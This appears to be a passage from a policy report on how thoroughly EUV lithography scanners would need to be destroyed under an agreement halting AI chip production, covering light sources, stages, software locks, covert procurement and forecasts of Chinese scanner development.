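The collector would lose a tenth of its reflectivity in 46 days and half in about 230 days. According to Panici and Ruzic, the industry counts a collector as worn out when it has lost half its reflectivity. For a 500-watt source, Panici and Ruzic assume faster wear, 0.08 per cent per billion pulses, which would shorten the collector's life to about 145 days. At 60,000 pulses a second, the 230-day life would fall to about 190 days and the 145-day life to about 120 days.

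A busy factory probably replaces its collectors every four to eight months, or sooner if speed matters more to it than the cost of a swap. A secret programme could wait much longer, because a scanner can compensate for a dull collector by moving its stages more slowly. It would still print chips with a mirror at a quarter of its original reflectivity.

### Recoated collectors and spares

A used collector can be restored to almost new condition. Feigl, Perske and colleagues (2013) tested two methods in *LPP collector mirrors*. Renewing only the top of the original multilayer, where the damage occurs, recovered about 90 per cent of the initial reflectivity. After they stripped off the whole coating and applied a new one, the collector reflected 43.8 per cent of the light on average, compared with 39.8 per cent before.

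Other firms can do similar work. Rigaku's *Refurbishing Used Optics* describes stripping, cleaning and recoating multilayer mirrors from research laboratories, including one badly damaged after about ten years of use. ASML does not seem to publish what it does with worn collectors today. Panici and Ruzic write that the tin film has to be cleaned off outside the source, and TrendForce reports that ASML's new campus in Hwaseong, South Korea, has a centre for remanufacturing EUV components. ASML probably does not throw away large mirrors that it could recoat.

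Because collectors are replaced often, many are also outside scanners at any time. If each of the 314 operating scanners needs a new collector every 200 days, users replace about 570 a year. If cleaning, recoating and returning a used collector takes three months, which is a guess, about 140 are in transit or repair at any time, not counting stock near the factories. The equivalent estimate for low-NA projection optics was between zero and about 20 sets.

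A state would not need many collectors. Suppose it rebuilds ten scanners and runs their sources half the time. At the 2021 wear rate, each collector would last about 460 days, so 40 collectors would supply all ten scanners for five years. If the state could recoat them, it would need far fewer. Destroying the collectors would therefore gain little time unless inspectors also tracked the spares and repair lines.

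To destroy a collector, inspectors have to break or deform the body of the mirror. Scratching or contaminating the coating is not enough, because repairers remove the old coating anyway when they recoat the mirror.

### The drive laser and the vessel

The drive laser is harder to replace. A small laser produces short, precisely timed pulses, four large amplifiers raise their power, and mirrors carry the beam up to the vessel from the floor below the cleanroom. Ordinary carbon-dioxide lasers for cutting steel reach several kilowatts, but they do not usually need to produce such short pulses 50,000 times a second. The tin also reflects some of the light back towards the laser. The amplifiers would strengthen this light too, so isolators must block it before it disrupts the pulses or damages the optics.

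Trumpf gradually increased the power of its drive lasers. In an abstract in EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026), Trumpf's head of systems engineering, Jens Brunne, credits this with raising EUV source power from 250 to 600 W. The lasers now reach up to 40 kW. They need regular servicing, but users do not replace the whole unit every few months, so there are probably few complete spares. Only Trumpf and Mitsubishi Electric are known to have built a drive laser powerful enough for a commercial EUV source.

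A state that could accept less light would have more lasers to choose from. In the same collection, engineers from Active Fiber Systems, a Trumpf subsidiary, and their partners report that single 2-micrometre fibre lasers have exceeded 1 kW. They also cite an experiment in which light of that wavelength produced EUV from tin droplets with 5 per cent efficiency. At that efficiency, a 1 kW laser would produce 50 W of EUV at the plasma. If the remaining losses matched those in ASML's 250-watt source, about 10 W would enter the scanner. Nobody seems to have shown that such a source can run for months, but its laser would be far smaller than the one Trumpf makes for ASML.

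Many firms could weld the steel vessel and supply its pumps, but it is difficult to design a gas flow that protects the collector without absorbing too much light. ASML measured how tin ions leave the plasma and used simulations to improve the flow. A newcomer with a cruder vessel would wear out collectors faster and spend more time cleaning.

Droplet generators wear out too. Fomenkov reports an average running time of just over 700 hours, or about a month, so spares must be common. Of the main parts of the source, the drive laser would take the longest to replace with one of equal power. Destroying the laser would be more useful than destroying the collector, but a state could still use a weaker one.

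### Chinese light sources

In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype tin-plasma source with an output of over 15 W. The company says Chinese suppliers make 90 per cent of the components. Langdao was founded in 2024 and grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its staff expect mass production in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

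The 15 W is probably not comparable with ASML's 600 W. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) lists a 1,000 W drive laser and a conversion efficiency above 2 per cent, which gives about 20 W at the plasma. A collector would have to catch and reflect three quarters of that light to deliver 15 W to a scanner, which is more than a real multilayer mirror can reflect. So the 15 W was most likely measured at the plasma. With the same losses as in ASML's 250-watt source, about 3 W would enter a scanner.

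The company's specifications also include more than 100 hours of continuous operation, but EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* could not confirm that the machine on display was the model with those specifications.

Another Chinese group, led by Lin Nan at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, reported a conversion efficiency of 3.42 per cent in 2025. Lin used to work on light sources at ASML. His team used a 1-micrometre solid-state laser instead of a carbon-dioxide laser like Trumpf's. At this efficiency, a 10 kW laser would produce 342 W of EUV light at the plasma and perhaps 66 W at the scanner. But the team measured the efficiency in a laboratory, which is much easier than running a laser at 10 kW for weeks while protecting a collector.

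The Harbin Institute of Technology has developed a discharge source, which heats the plasma with a strong electric current instead of a laser. This makes it smaller and cheaper than a laser-driven source, but its electrodes are close to the plasma, so they erode and are hard to cool, which limits the power. Harbin does not appear to have published an output figure. ASML's first demonstration scanners used discharge sources, so the method can supply enough light to print test patterns.

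Korean experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV scanner within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University compares Langdao's announcement to the work of Esol, a South Korean firm that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment. Esol has printed a pattern with one of these sources, but Ahn sees little significance in this for commercial chip production. However, a secret programme would not need to meet the standards of commercial production.

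### Accelerators as a light source

A particle accelerator can produce EUV light without tin. In a free-electron laser, electrons travelling at nearly the speed of light pass between rows of magnets that make them swing from side to side. The electrons emit light, which gradually arranges them into thin slices. The slices then emit light in step, which makes it much stronger. Changing the magnets or the electrons' energy changes the wavelength.

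The American startup xLight wants to sell such machines to chip factories. Its slides show one accelerator serving several scanners, in bays of six low-NA or four high-NA machines. Tsinghua University is working on a related method called steady-state microbunching (SSMB), in which a laser divides electrons that keep circulating in a ring into tiny bunches. Tsinghua physicists and German colleagues demonstrated the basic mechanism in 2021 at a ring in Berlin, using infrared light. Their planned EUV ring would deliver about 1,000 W and measure 100 to 150 metres around, or 30 to 50 metres across. It could fit inside a large industrial hall but would need heavy radiation shielding.

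More compact machines are further from being useful. According to the 2026 workshop abstracts, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has run a free-electron laser for over eight hours with electrons from a laser-driven accelerator, but at a wavelength of 400 nm, about 30 times too long. Another method converts laser light directly into EUV in a gas. The highest average power the abstracts report for it is 3 microwatts, a millionth of what Langdao's source might deliver to a scanner.

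An accelerator could replace every destroyed tin source in a factory, including the collectors and drive lasers. It would not replace the illuminator or the projection optics, so if the parties had destroyed the projection mirrors, a state with a working accelerator could not use its EUV light to print.

### What a weak source could print

ASML says 250 W was enough for 125 wafers an hour. The tests Fomenkov describes used 20 millijoules of light per square centimetre, but the light-sensitive coatings he lists for 2018 and 2019 needed nearly twice that. A more realistic figure is therefore about 60 wafer exposures an hour at 250 W, or one every four hours for each watt.

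The table extends this to a year, assuming that the scanner prints half the time, each finished wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, and each wafer yields 30 working large AI chips. These assumptions are rough guesses, and a state could reduce the number of EUV exposures by printing some layers with DUV.

| Power entering the scanner | Exposures an hour | Finished wafers a year | Working chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
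| 3 W (Langdao's prototype, after likely losses) | 0.75 | 160 | 5,000 |
| 15 W | 4 | 820 | 25,000 |
| 60 W | 15 | 3,300 | 100,000 |
| 250 W | 60 | 13,700 | 410,000 |

Ten scanners with 3 W each would make about 250,000 chips in five years. No company would run a factory this way, but doing so would seriously violate an agreement that had stopped AI chip production.

Slow printing makes alignment harder. At 3 W, one exposure takes 80 minutes, and the stages and mirrors have to stay aligned throughout, even if the temperature drifts. The mirrors do stay cooler than in a fast scanner, and random variation between pulses matters less. If the weak source fires as often as a 250-watt one, each point on the wafer receives about 80 times as many pulses, which reduces the random error in the dose by a factor of nine. Reliability is a bigger obstacle, because 100 hours of continuous running is enough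 for only 75 exposures, and the scanner in this example has to print more than 3,000 a year.

A state that had kept good projection optics and stages could probably make a small number of chips in secret with a weak source. Destroying the original sources would still limit its output if inspectors had missed some optics. On these figures, a scanner rebuilt with a 3 W source would make about 1/80 as many chips as one with its old 250 W source, and the gap would close only as the state improved the new source.

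## Wafer stages, reticle stages and the sensors that steer them

Even with a weak light source, a scanner has to place each layer of a chip within a few nanometres of the layer below. The stages carry the wafer and the reticle, and sensors measure the stages' positions. A state would recover more easily from losing its stages than from losing its projection optics, because firms in several countries make accurate stages and a slow scanner can use a much simpler stage than a fast one.

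### How a stage moves

A wafer stage floats on a magnetic field, so nothing rubs against it. In an EUV scanner, it hovers over a plate of permanent magnets. The magnetic field pushes on the stage's coils when they carry a current, and a computer can lift, move and turn the stage by adjusting the current in each coil. Engineers call this a planar motor. Mikroniek's *Planar actuator* (2009) describes an experimental version with the magnets in the moving part, which used about 40 W to hover 1 mm above the coils.

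*Active Compensation of Position Dependent Flexible Dynamics in High-Precision Mechatronics* (Broens, Butler and colleagues, 2024) describes an EUV wafer stage with two sets of motors. A planar motor moves the wafer over long distances and is accurate to micrometres. Six voice coils, which work like the coil in a loudspeaker, then position it over a short range to within less than a nanometre. When the stage accelerates, a heavy balance mass recoils in the opposite direction, which keeps much of the vibration away from the optics.

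Sensors measure the wafer's position about 20,000 times a second with an accuracy of around 60 pm, according to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*. At 0.5 metres a second, the wafer moves 25 micrometres between readings, which is 25,000 times as large as a 1 nm error. The computer must therefore calculate most of the force in advance from the planned path and use the readings to correct the remaining error.

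At high acceleration, the stage also bends and vibrates. Broens and colleagues wrote software that estimates the main vibration from the position readings and counteracts it. On a real EUV stage, this reduced the vibration during exposure from 2.3 to 1.5 nm in one horizontal direction and from 6.8 to 2.3 nm vertically, without hardware changes.

ASML's scanners have two wafer stages, so one wafer can be measured while another is exposed. ASML shipped the first such machine in 2001, according to *TWINSCAN* (Timings, 2021). A level sensor maps the height of the waiting wafer, which can vary by 1,000 nm, and an alignment sensor reads marks from earlier layers to find where the wafer lies and how processing has distorted it. Raaijmakers (2021) reports that the NXT:2050i immersion scanner reads 55 marks per wafer at 295 wafers an hour, or about one every 12 seconds.

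The alignment sensor measures the positions of the wafer's marks relative to two marks on a small plate beside the wafer. The stages then swap places, and seven sensors in the same plate detect marks projected from the reticle. Together, these measurements locate the wafer and the reticle relative to the plate, and so to each other.

A scanner could presumably print with only one wafer stage by alternating between measuring and exposing. If inspectors destroyed one wafer stage in each of 100 scanners, the owner might still be able to run all 100 at reduced speed.

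### Why the reticle has to move faster

A low-NA EUV scanner and an immersion scanner both shrink the pattern by a factor of four, so a pattern 132 mm long on the reticle fills a field 33 mm long on the wafer. Both have to cross the band of light in the same time. High-NA optics shrink the pattern by eight in the scan direction, so the same length of reticle fills only 16.5 mm. If the wafer moves at 0.5 metres a second and the width of the band is ignored:

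- Low-NA: 33 mm / 0.5 m/s = 66 ms, so the reticle moves at 132 mm / 66 ms = 2 m/s
- High-NA: 16.5 mm / 0.5 m/s = 33 ms, so the reticle moves at 132 mm / 33 ms = 4 m/s

After each field, the reticle reverses and scans the next one in the other direction. In a high-NA scanner, it scans at twice the speed. The fields are also half the size, so each wafer requires twice as many reversals, and each reversal must take half as long to keep output the same. The reticle stage therefore needs four times the acceleration, and the wafer stage needs twice. An ASML text on SemiWiki gives the same ratios, with 32 g for the high-NA reticle stage and 8 g for the wafer stage (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object).

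The two stages must also be synchronized. At a wafer speed of 0.5 metres a second, a delay of two nanoseconds shifts the image by 1 nm.

A secret programme could avoid most of these demands by printing slowly. With a 3 W source, one wafer exposure takes about 80 minutes. Each of the 96 fields then takes about 50 seconds, so the wafer moves at about 0.7 mm a second and the reticle at less than 3 mm a second. Much weaker motors would be enough and the stages would hardly vibrate, but slow drift would become the main problem.

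### How much error a chip allows

ASML's matched machine overlay test compares layers printed by different scanners. The limit was 4 nm for the NXE:3350B in 2016, according to Fomenkov, while Maas and colleagues give 1.1 nm for the NXE:3600D and 0.9 nm for the NXE:3800E. ASML's dedicated chuck overlay test compares two layers printed on the same wafer stage of the same scanner. The NXT:2050i has a limit of 1 nm on this test, and ASML's best results were 0.7 to 0.8 nm.

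A 7 nm-class chip can tolerate more than that, but with lower yield. Suppose a chipmaker uses two exposures to print lines at a 38 nm pitch, with each line and gap 19 nm wide. If the second exposure is off by 2.5 nm, the gaps alternate between 16.5 and 21.5 nm. An error of 10 nm would leave gaps of 9 and 29 nm, and many of the lines would probably touch.

Stage motion is only one source of these errors. *The Waferstepper Challenge* (Muller, 2025) reproduces an old ASML error budget that allows 2.5 nm for the stages straying from their planned path, 5 nm for drift in the measuring system, 5 nm for variation in alignment and 25 nm for differences between lenses. All of these have since shrunk, but the budget suggests that a newcomer who built an excellent motor would still have most of the work to do on measurement, alignment and lenses.

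Errors that repeat exactly are less harmful because they shift every layer by the same amount, so the layers still line up. A factory with dozens of scanners cannot easily send a wafer back to the same stage for every layer, so its machines have to match. A secret programme with one scanner could use the same stage for all the critical layers, and could then use a position scale with errors of many nanometres, as long as those errors did not change over time.

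### What is different in a vacuum

Temperature changes in air make a long measuring beam less accurate. ASML's NXT immersion scanners avoid long beams by using encoders, which are sensors on the wafer stage that read a fine grating from close by. The gratings are on large grid plates fixed to the same very stable frame as the lens. Warming the air by a thousandth of a degree causes an error of about 1 nm over a metre, but only 0.015 nm over a 15 mm gap.

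The wafer stages in an EUV scanner move in a vacuum instead of air, so they can use interferometers. The laser light reflects off the mirror block. Its surfaces have to be very flat because a bump in the mirror changes the interferometer's reading in the same way as a movement of the stage.

A DUV scanner can hold the wafer down by suction, which relies on air pressure above the wafer. An EUV scanner works in a vacuum, so it uses an electrostatic clamp, which attracts the wafer with a high voltage. A similar clamp holds the reticle. The wafer clamp has to be extremely flat. If its surface rises by 30 nm over one centimetre, it tilts that part of the wafer by three millionths of a radian. Because the wafer is about 0.78 mm thick, this bending moves its top surface sideways by more than 1 nm. Fomenkov's slides list flatter clamps among the improvements in the NXE:3400B.

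Without air to carry heat away, the stage depends more on water cooling, and its materials must not release vapours that would contaminate the mirrors. Even minor parts need special designs. *Design for low friction and hysteresis*, from the Dutch precision engineering society DSPE, describes a gas valve that must withstand 10 g and resist magnetic interference from the wafer stage. One version gives off less than 30 milliwatts of heat.

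### Who makes the parts

Raaijmakers lists ASML's partners for the NXT:2050i, and ASML's *Berlin, Germany* describes the products of the former Berliner Glas, which ASML bought in 2020.

| Part | Makers for ASML |
|---|---|
| Wafer stage | VDL (Netherlands) and Kyocera (Japan) |
| Reticle stage | ASML in Wilton, Connecticut |
| Wafer tables, wafer clamps and reticle chucks | ASML in Berlin |
| Mirror blocks | Zeiss and ASML in Berlin |
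| Grid plates | Not public |

Kyocera is best known for technical ceramics, which suit a stage that accelerates hard because they are stiff and light. Nikon and Canon also have stages for their own scanners, so firms other than ASML's suppliers have the necessary skills.

The clamps come from fewer places, but ASML, an established maker, recovered quickly from a 2022 fire that damaged part of the Berlin factory that made EUV wafer clamps. Within days, it had restarted production of DUV components there but was still working out how to limit the effect on EUV output and on servicing machines in the field (ASML, 2022). Later that month, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said he expected no significant effect on the year's EUV output and credited staff in Berlin, Veldhoven and Wilton, according to DatacenterDynamics. ASML shipped 54 EUV systems in 2022, up from 42 the year before, according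 to Maas and colleagues. The fire did not destroy the whole factory or its staff's knowledge, so ASML's recovery is little guide to how long a newcomer would need.

Grid plates need a grating accurate over a large area, and few machines can make one. Fraunhofer CMI, the US branch of the German Fraunhofer institutes, built a machine that places lines to within 2.5 nm on plates up to 1 metre by 0.5 metres, while holding the temperature to within 0.005°C. According to *Plymouth Grating Laboratory*, a company profile on Optics.org, the Massachusetts firm has the first commercial production system of a related type. A buyer could therefore approach at least one independent firm, which inspectors would have to watch.

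Position sensors have a wider market. In 2018, according to Bits&Chips (2023), ASML asked the British firm Renishaw for a laser encoder based on a product Renishaw already sold. The encoder was for ASML's inspection machines, which do not print chips but must also position wafers very accurately. Makers of other instruments and machine tools buy similar sensors, so a secret purchase would be less conspicuous than an order for EUV optics.

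### How good Chinese stages are

Several Chinese firms advertise suitable products, but their performance is poorly documented. Posts in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on the Sino Defence Forum, name Beijing U-Precision, a company linked to Tsinghua University, and Shanghai Pai-pin, which makes laser interferometers. The user tokenanalyst also posted an advertisement there from a firm called Kronos for "sub-nanometer" motion systems with planar gratings. YiNGUAN Semiconductor of Shanghai sells stages for inspecting masks.

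None of these sources gives a measured error at a stated speed. "Sub-nanometre" might describe the smallest movement a sensor can detect. Detecting a movement that small is much easier than keeping a stage within a nanometre of its path at half a metre a second.

The scanners themselves are better evidence of how good Chinese stages are. Chinese chipmakers are testing domestic immersion machines, and TNW names the projection lens and the light source, but not the stages, as areas where China lags in DUV. So Chinese stages are probably good enough to print with, unless these machines use foreign ones. They may still be slower or less reliable than ASML's. TrendForce, citing Reuters and The Information, reports that the new scanner may trail ASML's in performance and reliability. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an equipment executive recalls a customer whose SMEE scanner still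 did not work properly after a year, though any module could have been at fault.

Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that many Chinese firms also buy foreign chip equipment to study how its subsystems fit together, and never use it for production.

### Replacement stages in older ASML scanners

Export rules let ASML maintain older immersion scanners in China but restrict it from substantially upgrading them. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers get around this by buying stages, optics, sensors and control subsystems on the secondary market, mainly to improve overlay. Some of these parts come from suppliers that operate in a regulatory grey zone rather than from dismantled scanners.

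If the report is right, people outside ASML can remove a wafer stage from one scanner, install it in another and calibrate it well enough to justify the effort. The report doesn't give the number of machines upgraded or their overlay before and after the upgrade. It also leaves unclear whether anyone outside ASML's supply chain has built a complete new stage or all the stages were salvaged. If they were all salvaged, destroying every retired stage would eventually exhaust the supply.

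The upgrades concern DUV machines, but EUV scanners are also modular. *The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues) shows that technicians can remove the high-NA reticle stage without taking out other parts, and that the interface of the wafer stage and clamp shortens recovery after a swap. Individual mirror modules in the high-NA projection optics can also be exchanged, so inspectors should count both single mirrors and complete sets as spares.

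The wafer stage of a high-NA scanner might also serve as a spare for a low-NA scanner. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, the two types share a bottom module that includes the wafer stages.

### Which parts are hard to replace

Many firms could make the motors, magnets, cooling and frames. In *High-precision magnetic levitation stage for photolithography*, Kim and Trumper described a levitated stage in the 1990s that had a single moving part and moved over an area of 50 by 50 mm. *Frequency domain identification for multivariable motion control systems* (2025) describes a prototype wafer stage with 17 actuators that is accurate to less than a micrometre. It takes 10,000 readings a second, half as many as ASML's. A capable engineering group can evidently make a stage float and move accurately, but a scanner's errors must be hundreds of times smaller than a micrometre.

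The clamps, mirror blocks, grid plates and alignment sensors account for much of that difference. They need special materials, very accurate surfaces and instruments to check those surfaces. They are still easier to make than projection mirrors. If engineers have mapped a bump in a stage's mirror block, the computer can subtract it from each reading, but software cannot correct for the light scattered by fine bumps on a projection mirror.

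These maps are part of the scanner's calibration data, along with records of how its stages vibrate and its lens heats up. Losing the data would stop accurate printing, but the owner could measure most of it again with the scanner itself. ASML's overlay test prints a grid of 49 marks in each field, prints a second layer and uses the alignment sensor to compare the two. Engineers can also separate the machine's errors from the wafer's by measuring one wafer in several positions and orientations, since only the wafer's errors move with it.

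The control software is harder to recreate because it solves problems that a newcomer might not know about. For example, ASML found that as a DUV reticle accelerates, air pressure bends the pellicle, the thin film that protects it, which moves the image by 0.5 to 1 nm. Software now predicts this effect to within 0.1 to 0.2 nm. A secret programme could do without many such refinements, and it might have a copy of the original software.

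### Software locks and remote shutdown

The parties could consider locking the scanners instead of breaking them. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by the OECD, ASML can remotely shut down TSMC's EUV machines. This suggests that some such mechanism exists, but no public source explains how it works.

If the scanner runs until it receives a command to stop, the owner can disconnect it from the network before the command arrives. A stronger lock would stop the scanner unless it regularly received a new authorisation that only the key holder could create. To keep running it without authorisation, the owner would have to alter the software that checks the authorisation or replace the computers that run that software. Designers could make this harder by also putting checks in the motor drives and sensors, but the owner could replace those electronics.

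A state could prepare by copying the software and recording the signals between modules while its scanners still worked. Broens and colleagues showed that engineers can run new control software on an existing EUV stage, though their team included ASML staff with full knowledge of the machine. Outsiders would need much longer, but they could divide the work among many people, test each change on a real scanner and keep trying for years. Whoever held the keys could also unlock its own machines at any time, so a lock controlled by the Netherlands would not prevent an open rebuild there.

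Locks are therefore a poor substitute for destruction, but they could keep scanners idle from the signing of an agreement until inspectors arrive and the optics are destroyed. During that time, a machine going offline unexpectedly would be a warning to the other parties.

### What destroying the stages adds

As with the light sources, destroying the stages as well as the optics matters only if inspectors have missed some optics. Suppose a state has hidden 20 sets of EUV optics and 4 sets of stages, and could make 3 sets of stages a year after a three-year start-up. Within five years, it could restore 20 scanners if the original stages were intact, but only 4 + 3 × (5 − 3) = 10 if they had been destroyed. These numbers are invented, but they show that destroying the stages could be a worthwhile precaution for EUV scanners.

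It adds less for immersion scanners in China. Aishengna reportedly plans to make about 20 scanners in 2027, which would require about 20 sets of stages. If Chinese firms can supply them, production at that rate could re-equip 100 retired scanners in five years, provided their lenses had survived.

Intact stages could also help a state that is developing its own scanners. China's EUV programme still needs stages that work in a vacuum, and a retired ASML machine would provide two wafer stages and a reticle stage, with their clamps and mirror blocks. Its engineers could install them directly or take them apart to learn how they work. To prevent this, inspectors would have to destroy all three stages in every machine, breaking the clamps and mirror blocks as well as cutting the coils, because the coils are much easier to replace.

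## What a state could rebuild or buy in secret

China is the best-documented case of a state trying to obtain scanner modules that manufacturers will not sell to it. It has plenty of money and engineers, and no inspectors on its territory, so its progress gives a fair idea of how fast a newcomer can develop these modules.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV scanner early that year and was testing it. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* says the team consists of former ASML engineers, and Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* adds that they work under false names. The Chinese government runs the project. Huawei is heavily involved and has tried to recruit ASML staff on a large scale since at least 2020, focusing on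 Chinese employees. One of the recruits was reportedly Lin Nan, whose Shanghai group now works on light sources. A source told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' knowledge of ASML's machines.

The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, some originally from ASML's suppliers. It also used parts from Nikon and Canon, according to the AI Futures Project. About 100 recent graduates take components apart to learn how they work, and earn bonuses for reassembling them.

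China's EUV machine is crude and much bigger than ASML's scanners. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters described it. The optics are an obstacle, because Chinese suppliers reportedly cannot yet make mirrors as accurate as Zeiss's. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

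Nearly everything public about the prototype comes from that one Reuters investigation, so the details could be wrong. If they are right, salvaged parts and recruited engineers were enough for the team to generate EUV light, but the mirrors then delayed it. That supports destroying the projection optics first. It also means a single intact set of Zeiss mirrors might save this team years of work.

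### The scanner that allegedly reached China

A more direct shortcut would be to obtain a complete scanner. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senior ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

ASML denies it. The company told US officials that it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had made, including the 26 out of service, and that none was in China. It says that only ASML can transport the machines, and that it has never shipped China any component specially designed for an EUV machine.

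No evidence for the allegation is public. ASML repeatedly asked for evidence but had received none by July, according to The Economist. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 2 July that his government was not investigating. People briefed on the claim called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, though some believed components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties.

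The experts' view seems right. Inspectors could detect a missing 180-ton scanner by visiting each site on ASML's list. Missing components are harder to rule out. ASML's denial covers only what ASML itself shipped to China, and a customer or dealer elsewhere could have resold parts there. Heise reports that the Shenzhen prototype contains components from ASML's EUV systems as well as its DUV ones, so some EUV parts probably did reach China.

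Inspectors who counted only whole machines could therefore find all 340 and still miss a stolen module. They should open the 26 retired scanners first, because a theft from an idle scanner may go unnoticed. A running scanner stops printing if someone removes its optics, and its owner and ASML would both notice.

### Second-hand parts and intermediaries

ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. ASML also owns 24.9 per cent of Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes the optics. A secret buyer therefore has to look for parts that have already left the supply chain. The AI Futures Project describes networks of intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. One company might buy a sensor from a dealer, who would see only an ordinary sale, and resell it to a second company in another country, which ships it to the programme.

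Buying in secret works best for parts with many owners, such as electronics, sensors and DUV stages. It should work badly for EUV projection optics, because only a few hundred sets exist and Zeiss delivered every one of them to ASML. The riskiest time would be after an agreement is signed but before the optics are destroyed, when hundreds of mirror sets would be worthless to their lawful owners but extremely valuable to a secret programme. Inspectors would need to seal the optics soon after signing, even if destruction took years.

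A state can also steal designs. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML and related institutions several times, and a former employee took trade secrets to China, although ASML thought that theft was unlikely to materially harm its business. Copies of drawings and control software would survive the destruction of every scanner.

### When China could make its own scanners

The most detailed public forecast, published by the AI Futures Project in June 2026, estimates when Chinese chipmakers will use domestic scanners in large-scale commercial production, first with immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm chips and then with EUV machines capable of 5 nm.

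The forecast uses two methods. The industry method measures how long the world's chip industry took to bring a technology from early development to commercial use, and adds that time to the year China started. The product method matches China's best machine in 2025 to an old ASML machine, and adds to 2025 the number of years between that ASML machine and the point when chipmakers had what they needed for commercial production.

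| Forecast | Time the original development took | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | 1988 (first DUV research tool) to 2018 (7 nm production at TSMC): 30 years | 2002 (SMEE founded) | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | 1991 (ASML's first KrF scanner) to 2018: 27 years | 2011 (SMEE's first KrF scanner) | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 2007 to 2015 (ASML's NXT:1980Di): 8 years | 2025 | 2033 |
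| DUV, product, late | 2007 to 2018: 11 years | 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 1997 (US research consortium) to 2020 (5 nm production at TSMC): 23 years | 2015 (a national industrial plan) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | 2021 (serious development) | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 2008 (demonstration scanner) to 2020: 12 years | 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product, late | 2006 (demonstration scanner) to 2020: 14 years | 2025 | 2039 |

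The results agree quite well, but they are all based on ASML's history, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The industry method also assumes that China develops the technology as fast as the original industry did, but SMEE was slower. SMEE took nine years from its founding to its first KrF scanner, while the world industry took three years from the first research tool to ASML's first KrF scanner. That six-year lag accounts for the entire difference between the 2032 and 2038 results.

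For EUV, the product method's result depends on how good the Shenzhen machine is. The forecast treats it as equal to the demonstration scanners ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, but those had complete Zeiss optics. Heise dates ASML's first working in-house prototype to 2001. If the Shenzhen machine is closer to that prototype, the gap is 19 years and the result is 2044.

China could also develop EUV scanners faster than ASML did. ASML tried xenon in its light source before switching to tin, but Chinese engineers can start with tin because they know it works. They also have foreign parts to study, former ASML staff to consult, and more money. China's main state chip fund plans to invest $48 billion in its third phase, partly in lithography, while ASML's suppliers had to justify their spending commercially.

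AI is another reason to expect earlier dates. EUV scanners run on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already help write it. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to improve simulations, speed up laboratory work and draw more information from each experiment, but calls the size of the effect a large source of uncertainty. AI would probably help least with the mirrors, because someone still has to polish and measure the glass many times. AI may also make a secret programme easier to hide. If a small team with good AI systems could do the work of several hundred engineers, fewer people would know about the programme and fewer would disappear from their old jobs.

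The dates could also be later for several reasons. Chipmakers have to run thousands of wafers through a new scanner to find its faults, but Chinese firms have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them. SMIC and its Chinese competitors also have less experience than TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which all invested in ASML and helped it develop EUV. Chinese suppliers are weak in some materials. They have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) used with KrF and ArF scanners, and they have barely begun research on photoresists for EUV.

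Estimates of China's progress differ partly because they refer to different milestones. In 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, ASML's own EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 even if Chinese factories do not use EUV commercially until about 2040.

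### The first test of the forecast

A month after the forecast, news came that China had begun producing immersion scanners. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the programme as moving towards limited commercial deployment, a much earlier milestone than commercial 7 nm production. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, and TSMC began commercial production at 7 nm in 2018.

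Still, the reported deliveries are slightly ahead of the forecast. The AI Futures Project expected China to have a machine like ASML's 2009 NXT:1950i in 2027. If the machines delivered in 2026 are that good, the product method gives 2032 (2026 + 6) and 2035 (2026 + 9), each one year earlier than before. If they depend on Zeiss lenses, as the Financial Times reported of one model, even a one-year adjustment may be too large.

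The number of machines in regular use would be better evidence. If SMIC bought dozens of the Chinese machines and kept using them, the forecast would look too cautious.

### A few machines are enough

An agreement has to allow for dates earlier than the forecast's, because a secret programme can accept low yields and does not need a commercial fleet of scanners.

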